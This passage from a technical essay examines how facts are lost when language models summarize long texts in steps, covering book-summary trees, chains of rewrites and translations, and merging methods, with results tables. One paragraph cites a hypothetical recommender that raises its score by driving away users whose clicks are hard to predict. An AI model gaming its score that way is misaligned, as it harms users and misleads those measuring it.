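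The 12% drop in the score is also hard to convert into a share of facts lost. UnifiedQA can score some points by guessing without a summary, so the loss of useful information must be larger than the drop. The question writers worked from Wikipedia summaries rather than the books, which probably makes the loss look smaller too, because a fact in one summary is likely to appear in another. The comparison covers only one merge. Wu and colleagues did not test the summaries two levels below the top because the joined text could be quite long, so we can't tell whether the lower merges lost a similar share.

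Wu and colleagues' results on BookSum leave out the last merge. The reference summaries averaged 1,167 tokens, far longer than the model's final summaries, so they submitted the joined summaries from one level down. These scored 41.5 on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, against 39.5 for the best earlier model that wrote its own sentences. The result shows that the lower levels worked fairly well for their time, but it does not measure how well the last merge worked.

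On NarrativeQA, an earlier system that looked up relevant passages in the source had scored 32.0 on ROUGE-L, well above the score from any of the summaries. OpenAI corrected its announcement when it learned of that work. The gap suggests that many of the answers were in the text but missing from the summaries, though it may also reflect the summarizer's lack of specific training for answering questions.

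GPT-3 had presumably learned about the books in training, which complicates all these results. Without a summary, the 175-billion-parameter model answered NarrativeQA questions about as well as the best existing systems. Wu and colleagues used UnifiedQA to answer the questions instead, but GPT-3 still wrote the summaries. Some correct facts in the final summaries may therefore have come from its training and not from the levels below, which would make the loss between levels look smaller than it was.

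### Carrying the question through the tree

In a smaller test, Wu and colleagues ran the whole tree again with the question added to every task. At each node, the model had to answer the question from its text or, if it found no answer, summarize whatever was relevant. They then read the final outputs for 100 questions and judged whether each contained the answer.

| Final output | Correct answer | Partly correct, or possible to infer | Neither |
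| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the question at every node | 29 | 8 | 63 |
| Ordinary summary | 10 | 12 | 78 |

I find this the most informative result in the paper, although it appears only in an appendix. Both versions used the same model and the same general tree design. The change was to tell the model, in every task, what its answer was for, and this nearly tripled the number of correct answers. Many of the facts missing from the ordinary summaries could evidently have been carried up the tree, but the model left them out because nothing indicated that anyone would ask about them. The same problem arises with the second-smallest number in a long list.

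In the path formula, the chance of losing a fact can vary even when the model stays the same. With four equally risky tasks on each path, a 10% success rate means that a fact survives each task 56% of the time, and a 29% success rate means that it survives 73% of the time. Both survival rates are probably too low, because the researchers noticed that a substantial part of the dataset paired questions with the wrong book, and no tree could have answered those. The sample was also small, and the researchers graded it themselves. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 19 in 100, but a stricter grader might find a somewhat different gap.

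Adding the question means the model has to go through the entire book again for each new question. NarrativeQA has about 30 questions per text, and one ordinary summary can be used for all of them. Adding the question also doesn't help a reader who wants a general summary and can't say in advance which details will matter.

### Why the upper levels were hard to train

Merges were harder to train than leaf tasks because their inputs depended on the model itself. Wu and colleagues trained a new model to merge summaries written by an earlier model. When the new model ran on a whole book, it had to merge its own summaries, whose style and typical mistakes differed from those in its training data. The mismatch was worse later in the book and especially higher in the tree, where more of the model's own earlier outputs had shaped the input.

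They called this auto-induced distributional shift. The term comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which defines it as a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a content recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues were mainly concerned with systems that learn to raise their scores by causing such changes. The book summarizer had little opportunity to learn this because no reward passed between tasks, but its inputs still drifted from those it had trained on.

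Wu and colleagues didn't measure how much harm this did, but they noticed that extra training on leaf tasks usually led to better ratings at height 1. Labelers judged those merges only against their inputs, so more accurate facts in the leaf summaries alone can't explain the improvement. Clearer inputs may be easier to merge. Practice on passages may also have made the shared model better at summarizing anything.

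They trained from the bottom up for this reason. They began with the leaf tasks under the first height-1 merge, then added that merge, and moved on to the rest of the tree once the model seemed good enough. This first subtree covers only about a twentieth of an average book, but a model trained only on it summarized whole books about as well as one trained on the full tree. It scored slightly higher on NarrativeQA (ROUGE-L of 21.55 against 21.03) and BookSum (ROUGE-1 of 43.2 against 41.5).

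One explanation is that merging is much the same task at every level, so a model that learns it once can repeat it, which would be encouraging for deep trees. A less encouraging explanation is that practice at the upper levels should have helped, but the training there was too poor for the model to learn much from it.

Some evidence supports the second reading. Labelers agreed with each other less often when they found the input summaries less coherent, and those summaries got worse toward the top of the tree. The reward model therefore learned from noisier choices near the top, where the task was most important. Compounding-loss models include only the mistakes of whoever does the tasks, but in this experiment the people supervising the tasks also became less reliable as the input got worse. That matters a good deal if the tree is meant to help people supervise.

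The last large model from full-tree training was also noticeably worse than the one before, with lower ratings at every height. Wu and colleagues had done little tuning at that size because it was expensive. Only about a third of the tasks they chose for reinforcement learning were leaf tasks, compared with about nine in ten in a real tree. Their best full-tree model had traded some quality at the lower heights for better merges, but that trade-off doesn't explain why the last model got worse at every height, and they could not rule out a bug or bad luck. The failure of full-tree training is therefore weak evidence about depth in either direction.

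### Context that the tasks did not have

Wu and colleagues list the problems that the labelers reported in the summaries of whole books, roughly in order of frequency and severity. The first is mixed-up characters. The model credited actions to the wrong person, got relationships wrong, and sometimes called the protagonist by the name of a minor character or even the author.

The paper's samples show how this looks in the top-level summaries. In Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant*, a girl named Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family and her best friend, Mo, as a ghost. One summary, which labelers rated 2, says that the crash killed Mo, but two paragraphs later Mo is at a wedding and notices her mother standing alone. In a summary of Yaa Gyasi's *Transcendent Kingdom*, rated 3, the main character's brother Buzz dies of a heroin overdose in the first paragraph. In the second, someone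 called Nana becomes addicted to painkillers and also dies of a heroin overdose. A labeler's summary makes clear that there was only one brother, named Nana.

These two cases are useful because the conflicting statements appear next to each other in the final text. For *In an Instant*, the contradiction was probably already in the last task's input, so the model could have corrected the mistake there but didn't. Having the right information in the input is therefore not enough to ensure that a model repairs an error.

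Missing context can cause the same kind of error as in the "hand" example. In OpenAI's online demonstration, the final summary of *Romeo and Juliet* had Romeo buying poison to kill Juliet at her grave. The error probably began with his line to the poison, "To Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee", which is ambiguous if you read only the surrounding passage. The play is very famous and was in GPT-3's training data, but the mistake still survived two levels of merging.

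Some details become important, or turn out to be false, only much later. Wu and colleagues mention mystery novels, and their own summary of the first *Harry Potter* book includes the false claim that Harry's parents died in a car crash. His aunt and uncle tell him this to hide that Voldemort murdered them. *Character-Threaded Summarization for Long Documents*, an undated guide to prompting, uses the same example and describes this kind of error as common in early attempts to summarize long texts. A leaf summary that reports the crash is faithful to its passage, so correcting the error would require a later task to detect that another chapter contradicts it.

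The model repeated the lie about the car crash even though it had learned something about the story in training. When Wu and colleagues gave it a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the names changed, it still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort", although the character had a different name in that version.

Other material, like the novel's slow build-up of love or resentment described earlier, gets lost because too little of it appears in any one place. A summary can also miss something that runs through the whole book. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. I suspect this happened because most passages take his presidency for granted, so it didn't stand out as news in any single leaf task. *Evaluating faithfulness and content selection* (2024) found that omissions continued after GPT-3, with every model it tested on book summaries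 often leaving out key events, details and themes.

Labelers also noticed that the model's summaries focused more on the earlier parts of a book. The formulas don't predict this for a balanced tree, and they predict the opposite for incremental updating. Something other than the number of rewrites must have affected what stayed in the summaries, perhaps a tendency to give more space to whatever comes first in the input.

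### A remedy the team did not try

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues say they would have preferred to define the tasks so that a summary at any height had to be a good summary of the part of the book it covers, not only of the summaries below it. The lower summaries would then be an aid, and if they were confusing or contradicted each other, the labeler, and potentially the model, could go back to the original text. They add that this would be especially attractive if the model could also answer questions about the source.

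This would have changed what the training rewarded. A merge that repeated the car crash as fact would lose points, even if its input said the same, and the score for the final task would measure the quality of the book summary itself. The change would also have made the missing measurement possible, because ratings at different heights would share one standard and a drop between them would show a real loss.

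Letting labelers look up the source text would not have solved everything. A labeler has to suspect a problem before looking it up, and has no reason to suspect that a detail is missing if all the lower summaries left it out. Reading the whole source would bring back most of the work that the tree was supposed to avoid. A height-2 summary covers about a third of a book, which takes around four hours to read. Leaf tasks would have gained less, since they already had their source text and lacked the rest of the book.

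The team decided against letting the model return to the source when it merged summaries because GPT-3's context window was too short, the software would have become more complicated, and the labelers' job would have been harder. They left the idea to future work, and some later systems do use it.

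## Repeated rewriting versus compression: chain experiments

The final summary of a novel in OpenAI's trees was usually four rewrites away from the book and at least 300 times shorter. Either the rewriting or the compression could explain a missing fact, because heavy compression loses most of a text even in a single step. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test in which Claude compressed 2,000 pharmacology facts from 111,000 characters to about 3,000. The researchers then asked it for 20 of the facts, chosen at random. It gave 8 correctly and reported that the other 12 were gone. Recalling 8 is surprising, since 3,000 characters have room for only about 55 of the 2,000 facts at their original length. The summary may have stated patterns that covered many facts at once, or the model may already have known some of the pharmacology.

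To find out how much error the extra steps add, researchers need to compare two summaries of the same length, one written in steps and one written directly from the source.

### Chains of people

Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, made this comparison with crowd workers. They started from 16 abstracts in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long, on vaccination, breast cancer, heart disease and nutrition. In each chain, one worker cut the abstract to 1,000 characters, a second cut that summary to 500, and later workers cut it to 250, 125 and 64. Each abstract had eight chains, as well as eight control summaries at every length that workers wrote directly from the abstract.

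The researchers call the loss from the length limit the summary effect, and the additional loss in the chains the telephone effect, after the children's game. Both groups had the same task at 1,000 characters, so the telephone effect can only appear starting at the 500-character limit.

For each abstract they listed the main facts, usually around nine. Other workers judged whether each summary captured a fact fully, captured only its essence, missed it or contradicted it. Three people judged every fact. They disagreed in a third of cases, and the researchers reviewed the judgments by hand.

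At every length from 500 characters down, the chains captured fewer facts in full than the control summaries. The gap was widest for the studies' outcomes and conclusions. At a given length, the chains got the conclusion right about 25 percentage points less often. They also contradicted the original more often, and this difference tended to grow with each step. For example, one abstract reported that coffee drinkers had lower death rates after adjusting for smoking, but by 64 characters one of its chains contradicted that finding.

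The next table breaks down the facts that the summaries captured in full. Each figure is a share of that total.

| Target length | About participants, chain | About participants, direct | Conclusion, chain | Conclusion, direct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 characters | 38% | 35% | 10% | 14% |
| 250 characters | 36% | 32% | 12% | 16% |
| 125 characters | 32% | 25% | 8% | 18% |
| 64 characters | 29% | 14% | 4% | 13% |

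People who had the whole abstract dropped the participants' details as space ran out and kept the conclusion. People in the chains did nearly the reverse. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call this tunnel vision, and suggest that reading the original helps a worker understand what the study concluded. A compounding-loss model that gives every fact the same chance of survival can't produce this pattern. The pattern is a problem for task trees, because the composition tasks near the top determine what is treated as most important in a book and are the furthest from its text.

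Facts became less likely to survive each further step along the chain, so the loss of facts sped up. Keyphrases, such as "mortality" or the number of participants, became more likely to survive, so a researcher who only matched words would have seen the loss slow down. Facts also became harder to keep in the control summaries as the limits tightened, so at least part of the acceleration comes from the shrinking space.

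Workers who did well on a quiz about the topic lost significantly fewer facts when they summarized the original abstract. In the chains, quiz scores made no significant difference to how many facts workers lost, because the text they received was often already missing the information they needed.

Extra steps could also help. For each abstract and length, the researchers looked at the summary written from the best of the eight previous summaries, the one that fully captured the most facts. These summaries did as well as the controls or better on every type of fact except the conclusion and the general description of the treatment or exposure. A good 500-character summary is probably easier to work from than 2,000 characters of medical jargon.

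This comparison favors the chains because their starting point was the best of eight, while the control was average. A task tree would need a way to identify its best sub-answers to get the same benefit, and the researchers could identify the best starting point only because they had a list of the true facts. A poor intermediate summary made the later ones worse.

### Rewriting without compression

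Another way to isolate the telephone effect is to keep the text at about the same length. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues decided against this because workers could have copied what they received. Translation avoids the problem, since a translator has to rewrite every sentence.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English passages into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 passages of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections, covering books, film scripts and news. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and the languages were French, German, Dutch, Vietnamese, Chinese and Thai. After each round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet measured the share of statements in the new English text that agreed with the original. This score, called FActScore, detects distortion but not omission, because a text that drops half its facts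 and gets the rest right still scores perfectly.

Factuality fell slowly with French, German and Dutch, and fastest with Thai. Mistral lost more than Llama. In one news story, slabs fell off a lorry and wrote off a car worth £50,000, and the lorry driver was fined. After Llama had translated the story through Thai ten times, a bus was paying a fine of $50,000. After 100 rounds, a small car was receiving $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, followed by an explosion. The number 50,000 remained but described something else, much as keyphrases in the medical chains remained after the facts were lost.

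Mohamed and colleagues summarize each curve by its average slope, which ranges from −0.004 for Llama with French on news to −0.040 for Mistral with Thai on books. These slopes can't be average changes per round over all 100 rounds, since a loss of 0.040 per round would take a perfect score to zero by round 25. They are more useful for ranking the curves.

Chains that mixed models and languages lost accuracy nearly as fast as Mistral did with Thai:

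| Languages besides English | Models | Translations per round | Factuality at round 10 | Factuality at round 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French, Thai | Llama, Mistral | 3 | 0.063 | 0.04 |
| French, Thai | Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 0.075 | 0.04 |
| French, Thai, Chinese, German | Llama, Mistral | 5 | 0.054 | 0.04 |

Nearly all the damage happened in the first ten rounds, which already contained 30 to 50 translations. The curve then flattened because almost nothing was left to lose.

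The settings also made a large difference. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. When Llama translated through French at a temperature near zero, factuality dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. A plausible explanation is that a model with almost no randomness soon reaches a text that further rounds of translation leave unchanged. Factuality also stayed higher when the prompt explicitly told the model not to add, omit or change any detail. When the task was to rephrase news stories in English, factuality fell more steadily and had not clearly levelled off by round 100. These three tests used only 30 stories each.

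Stronger models lose far less. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Sicheng Zeng, 2026) used short work briefs, each containing twelve invented facts such as names, quantities and deadlines. A model rewrote each brief six times, working only from the previous version, with instructions to pass on everything. A fixed grader then answered twelve questions from the result. With a strong commercial model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six rewrites in each of five formats, and most of the loss came in the first rewrite. The model lost no facts when the prompt told it to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly.

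With Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model, between 61% and 82% of the facts survived. Those results can be used to test the compounding formula. The last column below shows what the result would be if all six rewrites had the same loss rate as the first.

| Format | Recall after 1 rewrite | Recall after 6 | Predicted after 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prose, with instructions to keep every detail | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
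| Lines of subject, predicate and object | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Fixed fields (JSON) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Free list of labels and values | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.20 |

The formula is close for prose but predicts far too much loss for the other formats. In those formats, the model lost a lot in the first step, when it converted prose into an unfamiliar structure, but afterward it only had to copy that structure. The work in a task tree also changes after the first step, from summarizing the source to merging summaries, so the error rate of leaf tasks may be a poor guide to the error rate of merges.

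Zeng also tested whether later rewrites would repair an error. After the third rewrite by the small model, a program replaced one person's name with a wrong one. Three rewrites later, the wrong name was still there in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in the brief gave the right name, so the model had no basis for a correction. In the compounding model, this corresponds to a repair rate close to zero. The error did not detectably harm the other eleven facts, which supports treating each fact's survival separately.

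The strong model's near-perfect scores suggest that a good model loses very little through rewriting alone, at least for short texts and a few steps. They don't show that a summary tree would be equally safe, because the model's task here was to keep everything, whereas a model merging summaries has to choose what to leave out.

### Texts that settle into a stable form

After many rewrites, a text may drift toward a stable form that depends little on how it began. Researchers who study the spread of culture call this form an attractor. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) looked for attractors in chains of 50 rewrites. They had six models rephrase, take inspiration from or continue 20 starting texts. They ran five chains for each combination of model, task and starting text, and tracked the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

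To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value:

```
final     = I + s * initial
attractor = I / (1 - s)
strength  = 1 - s
```

Suppose that, on average, chains turn texts of 1,000 characters into texts of 700, and texts of 200 into texts of 300. Then s is 0.5 and I is 200, so the attractor is 400 characters and its strength is 0.5. Another 50 rewrites would halve the remaining distance to 400. The repair model has the same form, and its attractor is the stable share of wrong facts.

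Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. The pull was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties and quickly fell to nearly zero. A separate test varied how much freedom models had within the task, and more freedom again produced a stronger pull.

A strength of 1 means only that the final value no longer depends on the initial one. This could happen because the chain preserves a particular style or because it has lost the original. Perez and colleagues did not track facts, so a text's length and tone could be exactly at the attractor while its content kept changing.

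Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) did track facts in *Lost Before Translation*. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a made-up news article of 195 words about a library renovation and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They repeated this for 100 steps in each of 100 separate runs. About two thirds of the article's 26 details disappeared in the first 20 steps, and the number remaining then stayed near 9.

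Survival depended heavily on the kind of detail. The name of the city survived in every run, and dollar amounts and quantities usually did. About a third of the dates and 30% of the vote counts remained. Percentages, quotations, individual claims and hedges such as "likely to increase" had half-lives of one to three steps. When the researchers then asked the model to rewrite the last message for a human reader, the average number of details barely changed, from 8.7 to 8.8.

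In a related test, they wrote ten versions of a short text on artificial sweeteners, ranging from extremely cautious to absolutely certain. On a 0 to 10 scale of certainty, the versions started up to 4.81 points apart. After 100 steps, they were within 0.60 points of each other, at around 4.4.

The library article also shrank from 195 words to about 50, and the experiment did not include 50-word summaries written directly from the article as a control. A simple calculation suggests that compression explains much of the loss. The final messages were denser than the article, with one tracked detail for every 5.7 words compared with one for every 7.5. Keeping a random 50 words' worth of the article would have preserved about seven details, fewer than the chains did. The loss may have stopped mainly because the text had stopped getting shorter.

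Levelling off is therefore common in long chains of models, but this is weak evidence that errors will level off in task trees. In the library chains, facts became stable when the model no longer had to cut, and in the translation test at low temperature, the model could reproduce its own text. But each merge in a summary tree shortens its input again. Most trees also have only three or four steps on a path, all within the steep early part of these curves. The human chains are a closer match because every step halved the text, and in those chains the loss of facts accelerated.

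### Direct comparisons between model summaries

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the human experiment with language models, comparing stepwise and direct summaries at matched lengths. The closest is probably *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (Pratapa and Mitamura, 2025). It used three collections of document sets, which included news articles and averaged 76 to 186 documents per set. Four open-weight models each wrote summaries in several ways. In the direct baseline, a model received up to 128,000 tokens of documents at once. Hierarchical merging and incremental updating split the same input into chunks of one document each. Another method retrieved the most relevant documents, up to 32,000 tokens, and summarized only those.

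Both stepwise methods did worse than the direct baseline in most settings. Pratapa and Mitamura also had an expert, the paper's first author, compare unlabeled summaries for 62 sets of documents. The expert could name more than one best or worst summary for each set.

| Method | Times rated best | Times rated worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | 45 | 4 |
| Direct baseline | 28 | 10 |
| Incremental updating | 18 | 21 |
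| Hierarchical merging | 13 | 44 |

In each method, the best intermediate summary covered much more of the reference summary than the final output did, and more than the direct baseline's summary. Later steps evidently dropped information that earlier ones had captured. In hierarchical merging, summaries became more abstract at higher levels and often left out names and numbers. In incremental updating, the model replaced important material with less important details from later documents.

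Picking the best of many intermediate outputs after scoring them makes the drop look larger than it typically is. The summaries also differed in length. Pratapa and Mitamura report the average lengths and saw no noticeable link between length and coverage, but holding length fixed would have been a stronger check. Their results make a telephone effect in models likely but don't show how large it is.

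In *What to Keep, What to Forget*, a survey of how AI systems compress what they have read, Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) point out that almost nobody measures repeated compression, even though agents do it all the time. They predict that errors grow faster than linearly with the number of compressions. In their small test, Qwen2.5 1.5B read a document containing twelve facts in chunks, and repeatedly replaced its notes with a summary of them. At the end it recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts. It did worst when it summarized most often, but it lost about half the facts at every frequency, so the result doesn't confirm that errors grow faster than linearly.

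When the system instead kept every chunk and looked up the relevant one for each question, recall stayed near 95%. This comparison shows that returning to the source helps. To measure the telephone effect, Colaco and Lahjouji would also have needed a version in which the model wrote one summary of the same size from the whole document.

### Measuring what a summary keeps

A fair comparison needs a measure that accounts for length. Rate-distortion theory, which is used to study lossy compression, gives the fewest bits (the rate) needed to represent something with a given amount of error (the distortion). Claypoole, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory*, adapted the idea to summaries. Their rate is the summary's length in words, and their distortion is the share of questions about the source that a reader of the summary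 gets wrong. Plotting distortion against rate for summaries of several lengths gives a curve.

Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, turned this into a test. They took English passages averaging about 5,000 tokens from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. GPT-5.2 broke each passage into statements, from its main points to finer details, and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. Various models then summarized the passages at increasing lengths, and GPT-4.1 mini answered the questions from each summary.

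They also define an ideal curve for comparison. If every question matters equally, the shortest summary that answers k questions contains the k shortest statements. Suppose a passage has five statements of 6, 8, 10, 14 and 22 words. An ideal summary needs 6 + 8 + 10 = 24 words to answer three of the five questions, which is a distortion of 40%. The ideal assumes each statement answers only its own question, so a writer who can combine statements might do better.

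Larger models generally made better use of extra words. In summaries under about 300 words, some small models did about as well as larger ones, but they improved little above 500 words. GPT-4.1 mini's longer summaries sometimes led to more wrong answers. Gong and colleagues suggest that inconsistent or invented statements in the summaries may have caused the question-answering model's errors.

All these summaries came directly from the source, so the curves measure the summary effect. The same method could measure the telephone effect if researchers added summaries from a task tree. For example, suppose 40% of questions are answered wrongly from direct 200-word summaries, and 55% from a tree's final summary of the same length. The 15-point difference would then come from working in steps. Researchers could repeat this at every level of the tree by joining that level's summaries and comparing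 them with a direct summary of the same total length. In the book experiment, this would have shown how much of the 12% drop at the last merge came from having fewer words.

Researchers would need to choose the questions carefully. Gong and colleagues had a model divide each passage into segments of at most 200 words, summarize the segments and merge the results before it wrote the questions, so their test itself depends on a task tree. If a theme scattered across the whole passage were lost in that tree, no question would cover it, and a summary that left it out would lose no points.

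## Book summarization since 2021: merging, updating and returning to the source

Models soon became able to summarize books from written instructions alone, without the training that the 2021 experiment needed. Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, reduced hierarchical merging to three prompts and compared it with incremental updating. Written as programs, the two methods look like this:

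```
hierarchical merging
    level = [summarize(c) for each chunk c]
    while level holds more than one summary:
        group neighboring summaries that fit in one prompt
        level = [merge(group, earlier merged summaries) for each group]
    return the summary that is left

incremental updating
    s = summarize(first chunk)
    for each later chunk c:
        s = update(s, c)
        if s is over the length limit:
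            s = compress(s)
    return s
```

Merging is fairly simple, but updating is harder because the model has to select, in one step, what to take from the new chunk, what to drop from the summary and whether to reorganize it. Updating also involves more rewriting than the chain formula accounts for, since every compression rewrites the whole summary. However, the model reads each chunk with a summary of the story so far. In a tree, the model summarizes a late chapter without access to the early ones, which is risky in novels that jump around in time.

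### Coherence and detail

Chang and colleagues bought 100 recently published books, averaging 190,000 tokens, for which they could find no summaries online. GPT-4 summarized each book in chunks of 4,096 tokens, once by merging and once by updating. Four people with proofreading experience marked every confusing passage in the summaries and wrote the question it raised. They marked 840 errors in the updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones. The table gives rates per 100 sentences because the updated summaries were longer.

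| Error | What confused the reader | Updating | Merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity omission | A person, object or place appears without explanation | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Event omission | An event lacks key details | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Discontinuity | The story jumps in time or perspective | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 2.12 | 1.18 |
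| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the plot | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Inconsistency | Two statements conflict | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Language | The wording is wrong or ambiguous | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The readers hadn't read the books, so these errors measure whether a summary makes sense on its own, not whether it is true or complete. An entity omission occurs when a summary mentions someone or something but leaves out information needed to understand the reference. For example, one summary mentioned "a mysterious man" without saying who he was. If the model had left him out entirely, the summary would have had one error fewer because no reader would have been confused.

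To test more models, the researchers had GPT-4 look for the same errors. The BooookScore is the percentage of sentences in which GPT-4 finds none.

| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Merging | Updating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |

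Llama 2 7B scored 72.4 with merging but could not do updating, because it copied text from the chunks until it hit the length limit.

For coherence, the two rows for Claude 2 support the prediction that a long chain of rewrites does more damage than a shallow tree. An average book has about 93 chunks of 2,048 tokens, but only three of 88,000. Using the larger chunks cut the number of updates from 92 to 2 and raised the score for updating by 12 points, while the score for merging hardly changed.

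When the same four readers compared pairs of GPT-4 summaries, they preferred the updated one for level of detail in 83% of cases and the merged one in 11%. They preferred merging for structure (59% to 35%) and logical consistency (53% to 38%), and by a smaller margin overall (54% to 44%). The result for detail fits the earlier suspicion that a single update loses less than a single merge. However, readers who don't know the book can't tell how much of its important content a summary has kept, only how much detail the summary has.

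Readers can also miss a large omission when a summary is highly coherent. With 88,000-token chunks, Claude 2 summarized *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of one family, but left out the first generation's whole story and concentrated on the end of the book.

*On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) tested updating with GPT-4o on scientific papers and sets of news articles. On three of the datasets, the model either kept its existing summary, and so stayed with the first document, or switched to the last one. The final summaries contained little from the documents between. The chain formula instead predicts that losses fall steadily from the beginning of a text to the end. Its constant loss rate can't represent a mix of updates that ignore the new text and updates that overwrite the old, which is apparently what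 happened here.

Training can make each update lose less useful information. In the 2021 experiment, the model earned no reward on leaf tasks for keeping a clue that a later task would need. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) adds such a reward at every update. During training, a second model that has access to the eventual answers scores how well the current summary predicts them. On its own, this reward would encourage the summarizer to invent plausible text that fits the answers, so another reward ties each new summary to the previous summary and the passage just read. On scientific papers and in long dialogues, the trained summarizer outperformed ones trained only on final results. The researchers also prove that losses accumulate from one update to the next when the summary is too short to hold what the task needs, though the loss can disappear if the summary has enough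 room.

### Putting source passages back into the merge

Merged summaries of books often contain false statements. In *FABLES* (2024), cited earlier on omissions, human readers found only 4 of 130 summaries entirely faithful to the book, and in the worst ones up to two thirds of the claims were wrong or only partly supported. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) argues that merging can amplify such errors. A model that merges summaries without seeing the book can't check them against it, so it passes false statements up to the next level along with true ones.

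A merge can pass errors up without amplifying them. If it keeps a quarter of the statements it receives, chosen without regard to truth, the share of false ones stays the same on average. The share rises only if the merge makes new mistakes or builds on old ones. In the nine-chunk mystery, for example, a model that has read that the cook borrowed the key might add that the cook was the thief's accomplice, to make the story fit together.

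Ou and Lapata's remedy is to send passages from the source up the tree along with the summaries. They tried three ways of choosing the passages:

- Extract: a separate model, trained for the purpose, picks up to 20 important sentences from each chunk.
- Retrieve: a keyword search uses the chunk's summary as its query and returns the passages of about 100 tokens that match best.
- Cite: the summarizer cites numbered passages as it writes, and a program keeps those it cited most.

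At higher levels, the program selects again from the passages already chosen, so they are always verbatim source text. Under "Replace", the model merges these passages instead of the summaries. Under "Support", it merges the summaries and uses the passages as evidence.

The researchers tested all six combinations with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on 151 sets of US federal court documents, averaging 156,000 tokens, and 194 books published after 2022, averaging 133,000 tokens. Chunks and merge inputs were both limited to 8,000 tokens, and summaries were about 1,150 tokens long. These lengths imply roughly 20 leaf tasks and two levels of merging.

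In the next table, each cell gives the 8B model's score, then the 70B model's. AlignScore checks a summary against the source. PRISMA breaks the summary and an expert's reference summary into single facts and measures how well the two sets agree, so it penalizes both unsupported and missing facts. "Merging with citations" prompts the model for citations at each level but never passes source passages up to the next level.

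| Method | Court documents, AlignScore | Court documents, PRISMA | Books, AlignScore | Books, PRISMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single pass | 79.3 / 77.6 | 42.7 / 41.5 | 60.7 / 57.9 | 33.2 / 35.2 |
| Plain merging | 72.9 / 76.3 | 45.5 / 48.2 | 55.8 / 57.8 | 37.8 / 42.2 |
| Merging with citations | 82.0 / 82.7 | 43.0 / 47.3 | 59.1 / 59.2 | 35.1 / 38.8 |
| Extract, Replace | 79.4 / 79.9 | 41.9 / 42.7 | 61.1 / 59.7 | 22.3 / 23.5 |
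| Retrieve, Replace | 84.6 / 80.3 | 41.8 / 43.8 | 70.2 / 66.7 | 23.3 / 25.4 |
| Cite, Replace | 82.3 / 85.8 | 36.3 / 40.6 | 71.8 / 78.4 | 20.3 / 21.8 |
| Extract, Support | 79.4 / 79.0 | 47.5 / 49.7 | 57.2 / 58.5 | 39.2 / 45.6 |
| Retrieve, Support | 79.4 / 78.8 | 46.1 / 49.8 | 56.4 / 59.3 | 38.4 / 44.3 |
| Cite, Support | 81.0 / 83.9 | 43.0 / 46.8 | 55.1 / 57.0 | 34.6 / 40.8 |

Replacing summaries with source passages produced output that matched the source closely but had much less in common with the expert summaries, especially for books. The output dwelt on casual dialogue and scene descriptions. Source passages use more words per event than summaries do, so fewer events fit into a merge of the same size. Increasing the 8B model's merge size from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the PRISMA score of Retrieve with Replace on books from 23.3 to 27.9, still far below the 38.4 achieved when the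 same passages were used to support the summaries instead of replacing them.

Extract with Support and Retrieve with Support improved modestly on plain merging. In all four comparisons, Extract scored 1.4 to 3.4 points higher on PRISMA and Retrieve scored 0.6 to 2.1 points higher. Cite with Support did worse than plain merging every time, probably because the models were poor at citing the right passages.

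*LongNovel* (2026), a test of how well models detect false statements in summaries of novels, points out that metrics like AlignScore often miss errors in long texts because they read only short windows at a time. Ou and Lapata therefore also checked the 70B model's claims about one romance novel by hand.

| Method | Correct | Contradicted by the book | Not in the book |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
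| Extract, Support | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Merging with citations | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Single pass | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Plain merging | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Extract, Replace | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

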